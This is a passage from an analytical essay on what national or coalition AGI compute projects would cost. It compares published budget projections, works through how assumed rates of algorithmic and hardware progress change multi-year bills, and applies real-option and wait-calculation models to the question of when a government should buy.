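| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | $150 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | $500 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | $2 trillion |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | $8 trillion |

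The 2022 row describes the cluster that trained GPT-4. Aschenbrenner counts the full cost of building it because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just the three months of a training run, and the developer also needs it for experiments and failed runs. Ten thousand chips at $25,000 each cost $250 million, and buildings, power and networking roughly double that.

The 2030 cluster would cost $5 trillion at the same prices. Aschenbrenner assumes that computing power per dollar improves 35 per cent a year, which cuts the cost by a factor of about six over six years, to over $800 billion. He rounds this up to $1 trillion, partly because he expects the site's power supply to be expensive.

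This calculation does not include algorithmic progress. Aschenbrenner combines it with the growth in compute in a companion essay, Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He expected algorithms to improve by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 100-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, with a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold. Together with larger clusters, he expected this to raise effective compute about 100,000-fold in four years. He cited efficiency gains as a reason to expect AGI soon and never argued that they would make it cheap.

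Aschenbrenner's one guess about the cost of AGI itself was that a cluster of about $100 billion, or less, would probably be enough. He gave no date, although on his assumptions the date matters a great deal. Algorithms improving 3.2× a year and hardware improving 1.35× would together make the same system about 18 times cheaper after two years, so if $100 billion would be enough in 2028, $5 billion or $6 billion would be enough in 2030. The trillion-dollar cluster is therefore not an estimate of what AGI costs. He suggests that it might train and run superintelligence, or AGI if AGI turns out to be harder than he expects, and says that having the most compute will probably still matter after AGI.

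His forecast of total investment has held up well. He expected about $500 billion worldwide in 2026, and the five companies that Brookings lists are likely to exceed that on their own, even after subtracting a good deal of spending for other purposes. The compute used in single training runs also matched his forecast at first. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his growth rate implies 3.7 × 10²⁶ by February 2025. Grok 3, released that month, used an estimated 4 × 10²⁶.

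Aschenbrenner's compute trend reaches 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by August 2026, but most 2026 models from Anthropic, a leading developer, used less than a twentieth of that. Investment arrived roughly when he projected, but less of it went into single runs than he assumed, and better algorithms contributed more to progress. A planner who used his trend to estimate the cost of a 2026 frontier model would have budgeted far too much for the final training run.

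Aschenbrenner also expected electricity to be the tightest constraint, and Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits him with seeing this before most of the industry. But he was too optimistic in thinking that developers could build large gas-fired plants in about two years. According to Dubach, the wait for the largest turbines has reached six years. It is too early to judge the forecast of a government AGI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

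### Paying to match an American laboratory

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) budgets $500 billion over four years for a coalition of middle powers, probably the EU, Canada and Australia, to build its own frontier laboratory. The essay responds to a June 2026 US export-control order that required Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, offers the essay both as a plan and as a demonstration of why governments probably won't attempt the project.

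| Item | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented and requisitioned computers until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity, grid improvements and new power plants | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
| **Sum of the items** | **486–511** |

The items add up to the stated total, though a few are doubtful. The $65 billion for staff covers about seven founders ($2.5 billion), 150 senior researchers ($10 billion), 3,000 other technical staff ($40 billion), and at least $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits would give up by leaving their old employers. Leicht puts the senior researchers' pay at $5 million to $8 million a year each, so 150 of them would cost $3 billion to $5 billion over four years, not the $10 billion budgeted. The electricity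 item looks too low. Leicht allows $3 billion for the whole period, but running 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres costs more than that each year at the 7 euro cents per kilowatt-hour that an earlier European proposal assumed. Neither correction changes the total much, and Leicht says the compute figures are only meant to be of the right order of magnitude.

The political payments, the most unusual item, include cheaper electricity for industry, money for regions that host data centres, and cash for people who lose out. They total $80 billion, more than the cost of staff, and no improvement in algorithms or chips would reduce them.

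Leicht bases the compute figure on the build-out that one major American laboratory has scheduled, which Leicht takes to be about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, rather than on an estimate of how many FLOP AGI needs. The project would serve fewer customers than the laboratory but might do more research. The budget doesn't account for efficiency gains separately, which is right for a parity target as long as the project gets the same gains as the laboratory it is meant to match.

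Meeting that condition costs money. Leicht wants most of the engineers to be former employees of frontier laboratories, because they would bring their former employers' unpublished methods, and calls this a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. Part of the $65 billion for staff is therefore a payment for algorithms. The $3 billion for foreign AI agents serves a similar purpose, since American laboratories now use such agents for much of their research and the project would have none of its own at first. Leicht expects both methods to become harder as companies become more secretive and restrict what competitors may do with their models. The project would also pay more than the Americans do for each data centre, and it would need the US government's permission to export the chips, but the budget doesn't include the cost of losing that permission.

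The total probably still understates the cost of parity. Leicht bases the compute on existing plans and notes that American laboratories will add to them. Leicht hopes for a frontier model within about two years of the project's launch, but expects it to hold its lead for only about three months. Governments would then have to keep subsidising the project until it found customers. Parity has to be paid for every year, and Leicht's total covers only the first four.

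### How the price of parity has grown

Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, in *CERN for AI*, had set a similar target in 2024 at a small fraction of the price. They proposed a European institute modelled on the particle-physics laboratory CERN, for the Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations. To be competitive with the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026, they reckoned, the institute would need 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each with two Blackwell chips. Over three years the costs come to €31.5 billion:

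- €13 billion for the GB200 units
- €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling
- €5 billion for connections between the chips
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff
- €1.5 billion for energy
- €1 billion for other operations

Other proposals for such an institute, they report, ranged from €25 billion to €110 billion.

Leicht's project needs 7.5 times as many chips as the 2024 proposal, and each costs roughly a third more once installed, so computing hardware costs about ten times as much. Both budgets aim at infrastructure comparable to that of a leading American company, and they are less than two years apart. Chips and algorithms improved during that time, but the target still became more expensive because the companies kept building. This fits Reddel and Pataki's warning in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that catching up will cost Europe more the longer it waits. However, the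 comparison exaggerates the rise if the 2024 proposal was too small from the start.

Juijn and colleagues describe algorithmic progress at length and point out that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cost users 100 to 200 times less than the original GPT-4. Their cost estimate leaves out such progress and also holds chip prices constant. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) wrote the follow-up report, *Building CERN for AI*, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a strong model with modest resources, and a week after OpenAI and its partners announced $100 billion of new data centres. They concluded that the developer with the most money would not necessarily win, but kept the estimate of €30 billion to €35 billion. The announcement should have raised the estimate if the aim was to match the companies' infrastructure, while DeepSeek's success should have lowered it if the aim was a model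 of a given quality.

Some targets are set as a share of world computing capacity. A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*). Europe had about 5 per cent in October 2025, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. If world capacity grows tenfold by 2030, European capacity has to grow thirtyfold. Better algorithms make no difference to such a target, even if only Europe discovers them, because it is measured in chips rather than in what the chips produce.

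In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. At Juijn and colleagues' cost per installed chip, €30 billion would buy about half a million chips, a sixth of what Leicht thinks one competitive laboratory needs. Those chips would also be spread over several sites and users.

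### The missing fixed-capability estimate

None of these proposals starts with a capability, estimates the FLOP it needs and then applies a yearly fall in cost. Aschenbrenner's $100 billion for AGI comes closest but has no date. Adding one would require a value for F, which is hard to estimate, as Cotra's anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion. People seeking approval for a project also have a reason to leave out falling costs, which can weaken the case for approving it now.

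The article on the OECD's site puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and says it could reach several billion within a few years. It treats this as a fixed cost that countries can share, like the cost of writing a book, while each country pays for its own copies. Although the article prices a model and not an institution, its estimate is also one of parity, because the standard for a "leading" model keeps rising. The estimate is much lower than Leicht's because it covers training and leaves out most of the surrounding costs. Leicht argues that the cheap training runs reported for Chinese models mislead planners in the same way, since research experiments and a laboratory's own use of AI agents take far more compute than the final run.

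Brookings describes a more limited aim, advising middle powers to secure enough capacity and choice to avoid being at the mercy of the United States or China, rather than try to match them. The paper recommends concentrating on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other systems where a buyer cares who controls the supplier. The estimated cost is several hundred billion dollars over several years, for everything from semiconductors to adapting industry. Efficiency gains should reduce the part spent on models. The paper notes that countries can get Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier for very little money, which weakens the case for training a general-purpose model. But it doesn't divide the total between models, energy, chips and deployment, so readers can't work out how much efficiency gains would reduce it.

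### Matching the estimate to the aim

| Projection | Sum | What it holds constant | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Ho | $122 billion or $244 billion a year | Share of GDP | 1.3× a year | None |
| Situational Awareness | Over $1 trillion for one cluster in 2030 | Growth rate of training compute | 1.35× a year | 3.2× a year, counted as extra capability |
| Leicht | $500 billion over four years | Parity with one American laboratory | None | None, but pays to acquire rivals' methods |
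| Juijn and colleagues | €31.5 billion over three years | Parity of infrastructure in 2026 | None | None |
| Brookings | Several hundred billion dollars | Independence in industrial AI | None | None |

The suspension of Fable 5 illustrates how the estimate a government needs depends on its goal. If it wants to be sure its hospitals and ministries will never again lose a system as good as Fable 5, it needs a fixed capability, and an estimate that ignores algorithmic progress will greatly overstate the cost. If it wants whatever the American government has at the time, because it fears attacks from systems better than its own, it needs a parity estimate, and a forecast of algorithmic progress will not reduce the cost.

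Leicht argues for parity on the grounds that the best systems will bring decisive military and economic advantages and that the United States will not reliably share them. If both are true, an older model offers little protection. The Brookings paper disagrees mainly about what the systems are for. It argues that in a hospital or a power grid, much of the value lies in reliability, operating data and control, and raw model quality matters less. That seems right for most public services but much less so for cyber-defence, where an opponent with a better model can look for weaknesses that the defender's model misses. A government with both concerns needs two estimates, since a combined total would hide that the cost of models good enough for public services falls over time while the cost of matching the best systems probably rises.

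A fixed budget suits research whose outcome nobody can specify in advance. It therefore suits Juijn and colleagues' institute better than their target of matching the leading companies' compute does. They advise Europe to fund 3 to 10 neglected lines of research into trustworthy AI rather than compete with American companies on the current approach to AI, because those companies have made years of secret algorithmic progress. Such programmes need a lot of compute, but it isn't clear why they need as much as the leading companies have.

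An American project that aims to build AGI first is the hardest case. Berg and Ho calculate how much compute an Apollo-sized budget could buy, and Congress could reasonably use that calculation to set a ceiling. But it doesn't show whether the ceiling is high enough. To find out, the planner would have to multiply the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the frontier rate of algorithmic progress and compare the result with an estimate of F in the same base year's methods.

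## How much does the assumed rate change a multi-year budget?

Berg and Ho calculate how much compute a given sum of money buys. A planner can use the same formula in reverse, holding the compute fixed and varying the assumed rate of progress. In Berg and Ho's calculation, three equal yearly purchases totaling $732 billion buy a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Suppose that the project's target needs exactly that much compute with first-year methods. Nobody knows whether AGI needs that much, but a different starting figure would change every cost below in proportion.

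The first step is to move all the spending to the third year. At Berg and Ho's hardware gain of 1.3× a year, a dollar then buys 1.3² = 1.69 times as much computing speed as in year 1, so

third-year bill = $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) ÷ 1.69 ≈ $576 billion.

Cheaper chips alone therefore save about a fifth. Two years of algorithmic gains reduce the bill further. At 3× a year, it falls to $576 billion ÷ 3², or $64 billion, and at 6× a year, it falls to $576 billion ÷ 6², or $16 billion.

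The table extends this to the range of rates that researchers have measured, using Berg and Ho's formula to calculate bills that they did not publish themselves. The last column replaces their hardware gain with a newer figure from Epoch AI, which found that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | FLOP needed in year 3 | Bill if hardware gains 1.3× a year | Bill if hardware gains 1.49× a year |
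|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | $576 billion | $439 billion |
| 1.57× (public methods only) | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | $234 billion | $178 billion |
| 2× | 3.0 × 10²⁸ | $144 billion | $110 billion |
| 3× | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | $64 billion | $49 billion |
| 6× | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | $16 billion | $12 billion |
| 10× | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | $5.8 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 20× (catch-up rate) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | $1.4 billion | $1.1 billion |

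Switching to the newer hardware figure lowers each bill by about a quarter, while raising the assumed rate of algorithmic progress from 3× to 6× a year divides it by four. Errors in the rate compound, so if the assumed rate is twice the true one, the projected bill is a quarter of the true bill after two years and a sixteenth after four.

But hardware progress is uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Without algorithmic gains, the third-year bill would be about $870 billion after two years at the slow rate, or about $240 billion after two years at the fast one.

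The bills cover the computing cluster for the final run but not the researchers or most of the experiments, so the total cannot fall below what those cost. Leicht's budget for a middle-power laboratory allows $65 billion for staff over four years. With that added to the table's figures, raising the assumed rate of algorithmic progress from 3× to 6× cuts the total by just over a third, from $129 billion to $81 billion, even though the cost of the run falls fourfold. Once the run costs less than about $16 billion, faster algorithms have little effect on what the government pays.

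### Why the 20× row is wrong for a first attempt

If algorithmic progress is 20× a year, the run needs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the third year, less than Grok 3 used in early 2025. The same target would have taken about 300 times Grok 3's compute with first-year methods. The whole project would cost $1.4 billion. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, or $1.4 billion about every two weeks. If 20× were the right rate, several companies would reach the target out of their ordinary budgets, and a national project would be unnecessary.

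Scher's 20× is a catch-up rate, so it applies only after some model has reached the target. Frontier progress could be that fast, since Ho's interval for it runs from 2× to 50× a year, but Scher's figure is not evidence that it will be.

### Chips already bought and chips bought later

The table assumes the government buys everything in the third year. If it buys in three equal instalments, hardware and algorithmic gains are no longer interchangeable, because better hardware helps only later purchases while better algorithms help every chip the project owns.

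Raising the yearly hardware gain from 1.3× to 1.49×, or by about 15 per cent, enlarges the run by 31 per cent if a government buys only in the third year. If it buys in equal yearly instalments, the run grows by only 18 per cent, because the higher rate does not improve the first year's chips and improves the second year's only once. Raising the yearly algorithmic gain by the same 15 per cent, from 3× to 3.44×, adds 31 per cent under either plan.

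Algorithmic progress also makes early purchases less wasteful than they look. The first $244 billion buys chips that can do about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a 100-day run, a quarter of what the target initially requires. If algorithms improve 3× a year, the requirement falls to that level after about 15 months, and the project can start the run without the other two purchases. At 2× a year, this takes two years. At the 3× rate, a government that waited until the third year would pay $64 billion instead of $244 billion, but it would start the run about nine months later. The early buyer could also use the chips in the meantime for experiments, which may produce some of the algorithmic gains.

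How much old chips are worth depends on the market as well as on their speed. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022, rose 22 per cent in a month to $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, although rents are usually expected to fall when newer chips arrive. The Korean news report of the rise, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), attributes it to a shortage of newer chips, which pushed customers back to the H100, and adds that rents had swung widely over the previous 30 days. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* says demand has also held up because some training work gets its best price-performance on H100s. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models also lengthens the useful life of older chips, although Ornn sells data on chip prices and has an interest in the subject.

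A government that buys computing capacity too early can probably rent out some of the surplus. If it waits, it cannot count on lower prices in any particular year, because a shortage can push them up for months.

The assumed life of the chips also changes the annual cost. Epoch AI estimated that, including the cost of capital, a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

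### Why the average rate gives the wrong bill

A budget calculated from the middle of the range of rates, which is what most people use when they are unsure, is far too small in this case.

Suppose a planner thinks that 2× and 10× a year are equally likely. The average rate is 6×, which gives a bill of $16 billion. But the bill will be $144 billion at 2× and $5.8 billion at 10×, and the average of those is $75 billion, nearly five times as much. The slow case accounts for 96 per cent of that average, because the bill can't fall below zero however fast progress is, but it can stay close to its original size if progress is slow.

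The gap widens with time. The average of the two outcomes matches a steady rate of 2.8× a year over two years, 2.4× over four, and 2.1× over ten. The longer the plan, the closer the right planning rate is to the slowest one the planner considers possible. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved the equivalent result for interest rates. When economists don't know the future interest rate, they should average the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today under each rate) rather than the rates, and over a long enough period the result is determined by the lowest rate.

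Ho's best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×, has the same problem on a larger scale. At 10×, the bill is $5.8 billion. If the logarithm of the rate follows a normal distribution fitted to that interval, and methods cannot get worse, the expected bill is about $53 billion, nine times as much. Almost three-quarters of it comes from the tenth of cases in which algorithms improve by less than 2× a year. The exact figure depends on the shape of the distribution at its slow end, where there is least evidence, so a budget office should treat it as a warning rather than an estimate.

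Studies of other technologies suggest that planners should expect errors of this size. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past trends had predicted the cost of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For each one they went back to a past date, fitted a trend to the previous five yearly changes and compared the forecast with what happened. In their basic model the error grows with the forecast horizon as

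average squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where the error is in the logarithm of cost, K is the typical size of a year's departure from the trend, m is the number of past yearly changes, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from random shocks that add up over time. The τ²/m term comes from having estimated the trend itself from a short record.

They also found that the costs of faster-improving technologies are harder to predict. The fastest in their data, DNA sequencing, got about 2.3× cheaper a year, with a K of 0.83. Algorithmic progress was not among the 53 technologies, and most estimates of its rate are higher. If it were as erratic as DNA sequencing, a two-year forecast from five years of data would typically be wrong by a factor of seven. The $64 billion bill could then easily be $9 billion or $450 billion.

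Farmer and Lafond forecast the median cost, partly because when the trend is uncertain, the expected cost grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. The median is a sensible forecast, but budgeting only that amount is risky because there is about an even chance that the actual cost will be higher. The government would then have to pay the difference or abandon the project.

### What has to be ordered early

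If the bill can't be forecast, the obvious response is to commit as little as possible and decide later. Private investors already do something like this. Epoch AI expects them to increase compute in steps of about 10×, checking the returns after each one, because a thousandfold increase would be a very expensive way to find out that scaling doesn't pay. The difficulty for a government is that large projects need orders placed years ahead. Epoch AI's estimates of lead times rise with the size of the investment:

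| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

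At this scale, the rate of algorithmic progress changes the schedule as well as the cost. If algorithms improve 6× a year, the $16 billion run needs one very large data centre. With no algorithmic gains, the $576 billion run needs new chip factories, which the government would have had to order before the project began.

If algorithmic progress is slow, chip supply alone probably rules out buying everything in the third year. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion of AI chips sold worldwide in 2025. The computing power sold is growing 2.5× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, spending on chips would grow about 1.7× a year and reach roughly $550 billion in 2027. About four-fifths of the project's $576 billion would go on hardware, so it would need most of the world's output. If algorithms improved 3× a year, it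 would need less than a tenth.

Electricity may take longer than either chips or buildings. GE Vernova, a large maker of gas turbines, had orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts in mid-2026, up from 100 gigawatts three months earlier. It was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens had a backlog of close to 70 gigawatts and lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). Berg and Ho expected a US project to get around such queues with the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and requisition resources, including power from existing plants. That would speed up the project but delay the utilities it displaced.

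Buildings are quicker, with *Trends in AI* estimating about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre and Epoch AI finding a range of 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI dates these projects using satellite images and permits, and counts construction from the first visible land clearing, so its range excludes the time spent finding a site and winning approval.

### Buildings and power before chips

A government can shorten the wait without betting on a particular rate of algorithmic progress by paying first for whatever takes longest to build and loses value most slowly. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data centre costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for everything else, including the buildings, cooling and land. In its model, each dollar spent on servers costs 24 cents a year over its life, and each dollar spent on the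 building costs 13 cents. Leaving a finished one-gigawatt building empty for a year therefore wastes about $1.8 billion, while leaving the chips idle in it wastes about $7.2 billion. A government that can borrow more cheaply than a company would lose somewhat less in both cases.

The size of the site still depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips and draws close to a gigawatt. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, it could do about 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. With no algorithmic gains, the third-year run would need eleven such sites, whose buildings, cooling and land would cost over $150 billion. If algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, the run would need little more than one site, and at 6× about a third of one. Committing to all eleven at the start would cost more than twice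 the $64 billion total at 3×.

Under a cautious plan, the government might build one site while buying land, applying for permits and reserving grid connections for several more. Epoch AI notes that developers can start the permit process before they have funding, and that permitting costs very little compared with construction. The government can drop the extra sites if algorithms improve quickly, and if they improve slowly, it has saved a year or more on each one.

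The project can then put off buying chips until a yearly review, when it measures how much compute its current methods need to match a fixed reference model and re-estimates the final run. Yearly reviews shorten each forecast, which reduces its error. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, with five years of data, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is half as large one year ahead as three years ahead. With the volatility of DNA sequencing, the typical error is a factor of 3.6 one year ahead and a factor of 13 three years ahead.

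The budget should be a range, with a reserve based on how much slow progress would add to the cost rather than on a customary percentage. A government that plans on algorithmic progress of 3× a year could budget $64 billion for the run and hold another $80 billion in reserve, which would cover progress as slow as 2×. Covering 1.57×, the rate from published methods alone, would take a reserve of $170 billion. Legislators could authorise the reserve at the start but release it only if a review finds that progress has been slow. The multiyear contracts that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress would suit power and buildings better than chips, because better algorithms could leave the government committed to buying more chips than it needs.

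Reviews help little with the items that take longest to build. If a review in year 2 found that algorithms had barely improved, a chip factory ordered then would not produce chips until year 6 or 7. To protect against that outcome, a government would have to reserve output from existing factories before knowing whether it would need the chips, and pay for the right to cancel.

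## When does waiting pay if nobody else is racing?

A government that reviews its plans every year needs a rule for when to stop waiting and buy. The rule is easiest to work out for a government with no rivals, and its simplest version is about time rather than money.

### Finishing sooner by starting later

In 1999 a group of astronomers at the University of Arizona showed that some calculations finish sooner if the researcher begins by doing nothing. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing speed a fixed sum can buy doubles every 18 months. If a job takes N months on today's computer, a researcher who waits s months and then buys a new one finishes after

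s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

If a job would take less than 18 ÷ ln 2 months today, or about 26 months, waiting only delays the result. A longer job finishes earliest if the researcher waits until a new computer could do it in 26 months. For example, a job that would take 41.2 months today finishes about three months earlier if it starts in a year than if it starts now. The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound.

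The 26 months is 1 ÷ g, where g is the log rate at which computing improves. AI training improves much faster. With algorithms gaining 3× a year and hardware 1.3×, g is 1.36 a year and the critical length is about 9 months. Suppose a project can afford only a tenth of the chips it would need to finish a run in 100 days. If it started now, the run would take 33 months. If it waited nearly a year and then spent the same money, it would finish about 20 months from now.

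Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, used what he called the wait calculation to work out when to leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away. Travellers who leave too early can expect a faster ship to overtake them, which may tempt a civilisation to keep postponing the trip. Kennedy called this an incentive trap, but found that there is a best time to leave. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) gives that time as about 635 years from now if growth continues at 1.4 per cent a year, with a journey of 145 years. The best time to leave depends heavily on the growth rate. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, used 4.72 per cent a year for the growth in speed. At that rate, by the 1 ÷ g rule, a journey that already takes less than about 22 years is not worth postponing.

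Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, fixed a deadline and a budget and looked for the purchase date that gives a developer the most compute before the deadline. Buying later gets better chips but leaves less time to use them, and the best run again lasts 1 ÷ g. With hardware progress alone, that was 3.6 years. Adding the algorithmic progress that Hernandez and Brown had measured for image classifiers cut it to 1.2 years. Epoch AI later updated the calculation, using algorithmic gains of 3× a year and hardware gains of 1.35× a year, and got 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). Frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4× longer each year, and if this continues, they would reach that limit around 2027.

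Developers can add new chips during a run, but they may have to choose most of the training method at the start, so better algorithms remain a reason to wait. Developers that rent chips have another reason to wait, because they can use many more chips for a short time close to the deadline.

Berg and Ho's 100-day run is well under the limit, so a government that can afford enough chips gains no time by waiting, though it may save a lot of money.

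### Buying something that keeps getting cheaper

Suppose a capability is worth V to a government on the day it gets it, and costs I today. The cost falls at a log rate of g, and the government discounts the future at a rate of r a year. If it buys in year t, its net gain in today's money is

(V − I × e^(−gt)) × e^(−rt)

Waiting a little longer lowers the price by g times the current cost. It also postpones the net gain, V minus the current cost, which loses r times that amount. The government should therefore wait as long as

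g × cost > r × (V − cost)

and buy when the two sides are equal, which happens when

cost ÷ V = r ÷ (r + g)

At a discount rate of 4 per cent and a cost that falls 3× a year, g is 1.10 and the right-hand side is 0.035. If a capability is worth exactly what it costs today, buying it now brings no net gain. The government should wait about three years, until the cost falls to 3.5 per cent of V. Its gain, in today's money, is about 85 per cent of V.

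| Yearly fall in cost | Buy when cost is this share of value | Wait if value equals today's cost | Wait if value is ten times today's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 8.1% | 5.6 years | 5 months |
| 2× | 5.5% | 4.2 years | 10 months |
| 3× | 3.5% | 3.0 years | 11 months |
| 6× | 2.2% | 2.1 years | 10 months |
| 10× | 1.7% | 1.8 years | 9 months |

Faster progress makes the government wait for a lower price, but the price also falls to that level sooner. In the third column, the government facing the slowest progress waits longest.

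The last column matters more for AGI, because people who want a national project usually think the system would be worth far more than it costs. If it would be worth ten times its cost, the government should wait less than a year at any of these rates. At 3× a year, that wait raises the net gain by only about 3 per cent, and if the system would be worth at least 28 times its cost, the government should start at once. Disagreement about whether to wait may therefore come from disagreement about how much AGI is worth.

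Few governments could put a figure on V, but they might be able to estimate the benefit in a single year. If that benefit is b every year, the rule becomes

buy when cost = b ÷ (r + g)

If algorithmic progress cuts the cost 3× a year, the government should buy once the cost has fallen to about ten and a half months of benefits. Doubling the discount rate to 8 per cent changes this threshold by only about a week. Companies already count delay as a cost in a similar way. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) counts the value of computing lost during a data centre's construction as a cost, and calls the value of having that computing earlier the "speed premium".

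### The option to invest

The analysis so far assumes that the government knows exactly how cost and value will change. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) lets both move at random around a trend. Their 1982 working paper begins with a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. Once it builds the canal, it can't restore the park, but if it waits, it can still build later. The benefits of building now therefore have to exceed the costs by enough to make up for losing the chance to learn something that would have changed its mind.

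Economists call this chance a real option because it resembles a stock option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. The option value of waiting is what the investor gains by keeping the choice open. It rises with uncertainty because the investor can invest after good news and decline after bad news. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

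The effect can be large even when costs are not falling. If the cost is fixed, the value has no trend, and the variance of its yearly change equals the discount rate, McDonald and Siegel's investor should wait until the benefits are worth twice the cost. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, that variance is a yearly standard deviation of only about 14 per cent. If the investor instead expects the value to shrink by 5 per cent a year, the benefits need to exceed the cost by only 20 per cent, because the investor expects to lose value by waiting.

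For AI training, the trend in cost matters much more than its randomness. With no randomness and a falling cost, McDonald and Siegel's formula reduces to the r ÷ (r + g) rule. Under that rule, if the cost falls 3× a year, the government should buy when the value is 28 times the cost. If the cost were also as volatile as that of DNA sequencing in Farmer and Lafond's data, and the expected cost still fell 3× a year, the required ratio would rise to about 37. At that rate of decline, the cost falls enough to make up the difference in three months.

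### Uncertainty that waiting resolves, and uncertainty that it doesn't

Waiting helps only if information arrives while the government waits. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separated uncertainty about input costs, such as wages and materials, from technical uncertainty about how much work the project will take. Input prices change whether or not anyone is building, but an investor can find out how much work the project will take only by doing it.

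Pindyck gives an example of each. In the first, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 now, and next year it will cost either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing now gains $0.20. Waiting a year and investing only if the cost falls gains $0.60 on average (half of $1.20), if the interest rate is zero.

In the second example, a project worth $2.80 needs $1 of work, after which there is an even chance that it will need another $4. The expected cost is $3, so by an ordinary calculation the project isn't worth starting. But the investor can spend the $1 and give up if the project needs the extra $4. The expected gain is then half of $2.80, minus $1, or $0.40. The investor should start at once, because only doing the first $1 of work will show whether the extra $4 is needed.

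The full model combines both kinds. If K is the expected cost of finishing the project, then over a short period

change in K = −spending + β × √(spending × K) × (shock 1) + γ × K × (shock 2)

The first shock is technical and disappears when spending is zero. The second, to input costs, continues regardless. Pindyck worked out the highest expected cost at which an investor should start a project worth 10, if the investor can spend at most 2 a year and the discount rate is 5 per cent:

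| Uncertainty | Start if expected cost is below |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9 |
| Technical, with a standard deviation of about half the expected cost | 10.7 |
| Input costs that typically move 20% a year | 4.9 |
| Both | 5.9 |

Even with no uncertainty the limit is below 10, because the payoff arrives only when the project is finished. Technical uncertainty raises the limit above 10, so an investor may be right to start a project that looks like a loss. Input-cost uncertainty lowers the limit, and its effect is stronger. Pindyck expected input-cost uncertainty to matter more for most large industrial projects, and technical uncertainty to matter more only for some investments, such as research programmes.

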